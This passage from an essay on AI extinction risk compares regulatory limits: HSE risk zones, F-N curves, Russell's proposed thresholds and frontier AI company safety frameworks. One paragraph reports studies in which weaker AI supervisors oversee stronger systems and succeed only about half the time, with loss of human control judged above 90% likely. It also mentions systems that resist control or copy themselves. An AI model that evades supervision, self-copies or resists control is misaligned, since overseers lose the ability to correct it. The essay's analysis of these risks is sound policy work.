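So contractualism, the theory that best protects one person from the majority, gives almost no weight to the largest group that extinction would affect. Jonas avoids this problem because the duty he describes doesn't depend on anyone having a claim. Contractualists could still object strongly to a technology that might kill everyone in fifty years, because many people not yet born would be alive by then and have a complaint about being killed.

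### Those who would die waiting

Nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to a delay either. Suppose ten years of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. The patient with a year to live would lose about 18 expected years of life from the delay. A newborn, who benefits most from greater safety, would gain only about 8.

Frick's view seems to favour the patient. Rüger describes Frick's example of a trapped miner who will certainly die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer and cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped man, because no other worker has a claim as strong as his. If there were 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that his theory goes too far in that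 case, and that it must be combined with principles that give weight to the number of lives saved.

The size of the losses also matters. At present rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Going ahead at once would add 9 percentage points of risk for 8 billion people, or 720 million expected deaths. The totals are similar, but those who die waiting miss a 90% chance of 20 more years, while a typical person killed by going ahead at once loses the 40 years they had left and the 20 they would have gained. Going ahead at once therefore loses almost four times as many expected years of life as waiting.

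Failing to save someone also differs from killing him. Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose on them, and an illness is not usually such a risk. A defender of rapid development can answer that a ban actively stops a willing developer from treating the patient. That argument would be strong if the treatment endangered only the patient, who could consent to it as he could to surgery, but he can't consent for everyone else.

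Getting everyone's consent would be impossible. As Hansson points out, if everyone had to agree to every risk, one person could stop his neighbours from driving and they could stop him from heating his house with coal. Both launching and waiting endanger somebody, so a rule of unanimous consent would forbid both. Delay is the better default because people can end it later. Ending it later won't help those who die before then, which is a reason to spend heavily on ordinary medicine during the delay.

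### The most optimistic developer decides

If any of several groups can act alone, the group that most underestimates the danger is likely to act first. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if everyone is well-meaning and competent.

Suppose ten laboratories could each launch a dangerous system, and each would accept a risk of extinction of up to 20%. The true risk is 30%, so none should launch. Their estimates are right on average but contain independent errors, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each laboratory then has about a 16% chance of estimating a risk below 20%.

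| Who can launch | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| One laboratory | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% |
| Any one of ten | 82% |
| Ten, by majority vote | 0.2% |

With ten laboratories, the lowest estimate will average about 15%. For the danger to be the same as with one laboratory, each would have to launch only if its own estimate were below about 9%. A laboratory that knows the others have studied the same system and chosen not to launch it should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake.

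A vote helps less if all ten laboratories rely on the same flawed test, because their errors are then no longer independent. Giving every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken laboratory can block a launch. If the true risk were 10%, each laboratory would have a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it above 20%, and there would be an 82% chance that at least one blocked a launch that all ten would have supported if they had known the true risk. Blocking that launch would be a much smaller mistake than causing extinction, but it could still lead to many deaths.

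### Whose judgement should count?

The laboratories in this example agree about how much risk to accept, but real people often disagree, and pooling estimates doesn't tell them whose limit to use. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unusual group has had too much influence over the study of existential risk. They trace the field's main ideas to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a wish to move beyond human biology, the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and a very strong concern for the far future.

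They think few people hold all these beliefs. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of an association for transhumanists, who want to transform human biology, 90% of respondents were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

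These values can enter an estimate of risk unnoticed. Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes even a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology. If the world voted to live that way, an analyst using the definition would count that as a catastrophe. They recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from how good its future should be, and using public deliberation to help judge which risks are worth taking.

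The case for letting the public decide is strongest for setting the limit on acceptable risk, because nobody is an expert on how much danger strangers should accept for a longer life. It is weaker for estimating the risk, because engineers know more than voters about how a machine might fail, and voters may know very little. Surveys about extinction also show that people's answers change with the wording of the question, which is a reason to prefer long deliberation to a quick poll.

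Even in a fair vote, the majority might approve a reckless gamble, and people who voted against it would have to run the risk too. On Hansson's view, they would still have a complaint unless they received a fair share of the benefits. A vote would at least make it harder for one optimistic developer to decide for everyone.

### Who decides about AI?

Proposals about how fast to develop advanced AI are also proposals about who decides. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI through a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, their plan would cover research into better algorithms as well as the computers that such systems need.

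Under their treaty, a company could no longer decide for everyone by setting its own safety threshold. But the unilateralist's curse also applies to governments, since a government outside the treaty could still build the system if it judged the risk acceptable. A treaty therefore needs nearly every capable country to join, and inspectors they all trust. An agreement between only the United States and China would bind two of the most capable countries, but their governments represent little more than a fifth of the world's people.

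Bostrom's argument from the interests of people now alive gives those who are dying a reason to oppose an indefinite ban. They could reasonably ask for a treaty with regular reviews, at which governments would have to show that the delay was still making the technology safer. In return, people who fear extinction could ask that no developer be allowed to end the delay alone.

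## Have governments or companies set a limit?

A treaty that delayed advanced AI until it was safe enough would need a standard for "safe enough". Regulators have such standards for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, and often express them as numbers. No regulator has set one for the risk of human extinction. AI companies publish their own safety rules, but these mostly describe which capabilities trigger extra safeguards.

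### Three zones of risk

In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the approach HSE had developed for nuclear power to other hazards. It sorts risks into three zones. HSE rules out an activity in the top zone whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk in the middle zone is tolerable as long as whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom zone are so small that HSE usually asks for little further action.

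The boundaries are based on a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year. The bottom zone ends at 1 in a million. The top zone starts at 1 in 1,000 for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000.

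Weighing benefits against danger is therefore legitimate only below the upper limit. HSE bases that limit on the idea, similar to Hansson's, that everyone has an unconditional right to some protection.

These limits would be a poor guide to extinction risk because they apply to each person's risk separately. If a technology had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be exactly at the limit for the public, but the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year.

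### What is reasonably practicable?

British law has required employers since 1974 to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the Health and Safety Executive wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, puts the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentions a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit of tolerable risk should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

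Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people, and a new valve would halve it. Over 20 years the valve would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, which is worth 82,500 pounds. If the operator had to spend up to ten times that amount, it would have to install the valve if it cost less than 825,000 pounds.

By the same arithmetic, regulators would have to require enormous spending to prevent extinction. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people prevents 8,000 expected deaths, worth about 13 billion pounds, or 130 billion with the factor of ten. But a regulator who looked only at individual risk would put a yearly chance of that size at the edge of the bottom zone, where hardly any further action is required. The required spending therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator also counts how many people could die together. HSE's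 *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements about disproportionate cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

### Larger accidents at lower frequencies

Regulators can also require more serious accidents to be rarer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, does this in steps. For faults expected to start more than once in 1,000 years, ONR's target is that nobody outside the site should receive more than 1 millisievert of radiation. The figure is 10 millisieverts for faults expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for rarer ones.

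Regulators often use a frequency-deaths curve, or F-N curve, to set limits on the risk of deaths. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a downward-sloping limit line on the chart, and the risks from a site should stay below it.

HSE has published one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements.

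One point doesn't determine a line. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE assumed a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, which means that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

If N is 8 billion, the permitted frequency is 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or 1.25 in a trillion. The table also shows a stricter rule, in which the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths.

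| Deaths in one accident | Permitted yearly frequency, falling in proportion | Permitted yearly frequency, falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 130 billion billion |

No regulator has adopted either figure in the last row, and there are good reasons to doubt both. They extend a judgement about accidents at one industrial site to an event that would kill 160 million times as many people. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

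The slope is also open to dispute. Supporters of a steeper line think a disaster that kills 1,000 people is more than 20 times as bad as one that kills 50, but HSE noted that research had questioned this extra weighting.

Regulators also disagree about the limits for smaller accidents, from which a limit for extinction could be extrapolated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British regulator treated a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss regulator set the limit at 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. If both limits were lowered in proportion to the increase in deaths, the resulting limits for extinction would also differ by a factor of 100,000.

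The proportional rule also counts only the people killed, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. And it implies that any outcome is tolerable if it is rare enough, but HSE believes that society finds some consequences "too extreme" to risk, however unlikely. HSE doesn't say which consequences those are, but extinction would be an obvious candidate.

### From a risk limit to a list of capabilities

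Koessler and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of threshold for deciding when an AI system needs more safeguards. A compute threshold depends on how much calculation went into training the system, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold depends on what the system can do, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that would be too much.

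Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable risk, then map the ways an AI system might cause the harm. It would use that map to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit without added safeguards.

If ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If an AI model is allowed to add at most another 1 in 10,000, the company needs safeguards before the model can double each group's chance. With a hundred groups, it would need them before the model could raise each group's chance by a tenth. The right capability threshold therefore depends on facts about the world that testing the model can't reveal.

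In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies considered whether a capability might lead to disaster, but mostly did not consider how likely that was. A capability threshold set this way can be too lax, or too strict if other obstacles would prevent the harm.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, bases a limit for extinction risk on the limit for nuclear reactors. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He adds that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

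His multiples are inconsistent. The ones he gave in 2025 imply an actual risk of about 1 in 1,000, far below the 10% to 25% that the same article attributes to heads of AI companies. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he later compared AI with the reactor limit and said that developers were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". But even certain extinction would be only 10 million times a limit of 1 in 10 million. His multiple makes more sense if he was comparing a risk of 10% to 50% with his own limit of 1 in 100 million. The developers' estimates aren't yearly rates, so any such multiple is rough.

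Russell's limit is also surprisingly lenient. Even if a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, so a limit scaled to the number of deaths would be about 1 in 8 trillion. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Taken literally, a limit of zero would forbid even a system that lowered humanity's total risk, if the system itself carried any risk of extinction.

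The table compares possible yearly limits. Russell and Kent proposed theirs for extinction risk, but HSE did not intend any of its figures to be used that way.

| Basis for the limit | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's boundary for the bottom zone | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's range | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 80 to 8 |
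| HSE's 50-death criterion, scaled in proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Kent's limit for colliders | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.000008 |

Tegmark's "Compton constant", which he named after Compton's three in a million, is an estimate of risk and does not set a limit. Tegmark and his co-authors defined it in 2025 as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with humans losing control of the Earth. They studied games in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one, and at one fixed gap in ability the supervisor succeeded at best about half the time. Tegmark put the constant above 90%. He wants companies to calculate it before they build such systems, but someone would still have to decide how low it should be.

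### What developers had to follow in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring a limit. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define criteria for accepting each serious risk it identifies, and explain how it will apply them. These risks include loss of human control as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies normally define the criteria as levels of model capability. They may add estimates of risk, but the code doesn't set a maximum probability for extinction or any other harm. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

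California's law on frontier AI, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It defines these partly by size, as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The casualty threshold is close to HSE's 50 deaths, but the law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk and sets no probability comparable to HSE's 1 in 5,000.

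The companies' own frameworks also list capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. A system that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, but doesn't set an acceptable chance of it.

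In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical, the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI still released the model, but with safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company restricted the full set of those abilities to a small group of testers.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It also covers systems that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews whether its safeguards have made the risk manageable, but it sets no numerical threshold for "manageable".

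In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on published safety plans and risk reports, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

None of the three companies appears to have published a probability of extinction that it would accept. Their frameworks involve judgements about how much danger is tolerable, but outsiders can't tell whether the cutoff is closer to one in a million or one in ten.

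### Would a number help?

As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. If it published a number, people could object to it and compare it with the limits for reactors and aircraft. If the company had to choose the number before estimating the risk, it would also be harder for it to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the number.

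HSE faced a similar dispute over nuclear power. When it published its first account of tolerable risk, many experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand. Some also argued that public discussion would only provoke objections to dangers that didn't really bother anyone. HSE went ahead because many people were worried and, in its view, should have an accurate account of the risks.

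The uncertainty is much greater for AI. American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit is workable because engineers can test the parts separately and airlines fly millions of hours a year.

AI developers have no comparable record. They have few past accidents to learn from and poorly understand why their systems fail. Governments hold much of the intelligence about people who might misuse these systems. No developer could now show that its system meets Russell's limit.

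A limit could still be useful for refusing permission, because a rough estimate is enough to show that a technology far exceeds it. If a developer believes its technology carries a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times the loosest limit in the table.

However, a strict limit would give developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate the likelihood of separate steps towards a disaster, so that no single assessor could easily manipulate the overall estimate.

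Companies might also treat a limit as permission to take any risk below it. The British system partly prevents this, because the duty to reduce risk continues below the upper limit. But HSE's criterion applies to each site separately, while extinction risks from different companies add up to one total that everyone faces. Companies would therefore need to share a single limit, and a company that joined later would need part of another company's share.

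Koessler and colleagues describe a related difficulty in deciding how much risk a company adds. If each company counts only the risk beyond what its competitors would create anyway, all of them may behave recklessly while each reports adding almost none.

Regulators can also act without setting a numerical limit. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it causes cancer and is very hard to contain, and HSE says such bans exist because no control measure could be trusted to work. Russell's proposals for AI are similar. He told Handelsblatt that AI systems should never copy themselves without permission, pose as humans or advise terrorists on biological weapons. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he adds that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines do.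 A regulator who adopted this approach would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and any standard short of proof would accept some risk.
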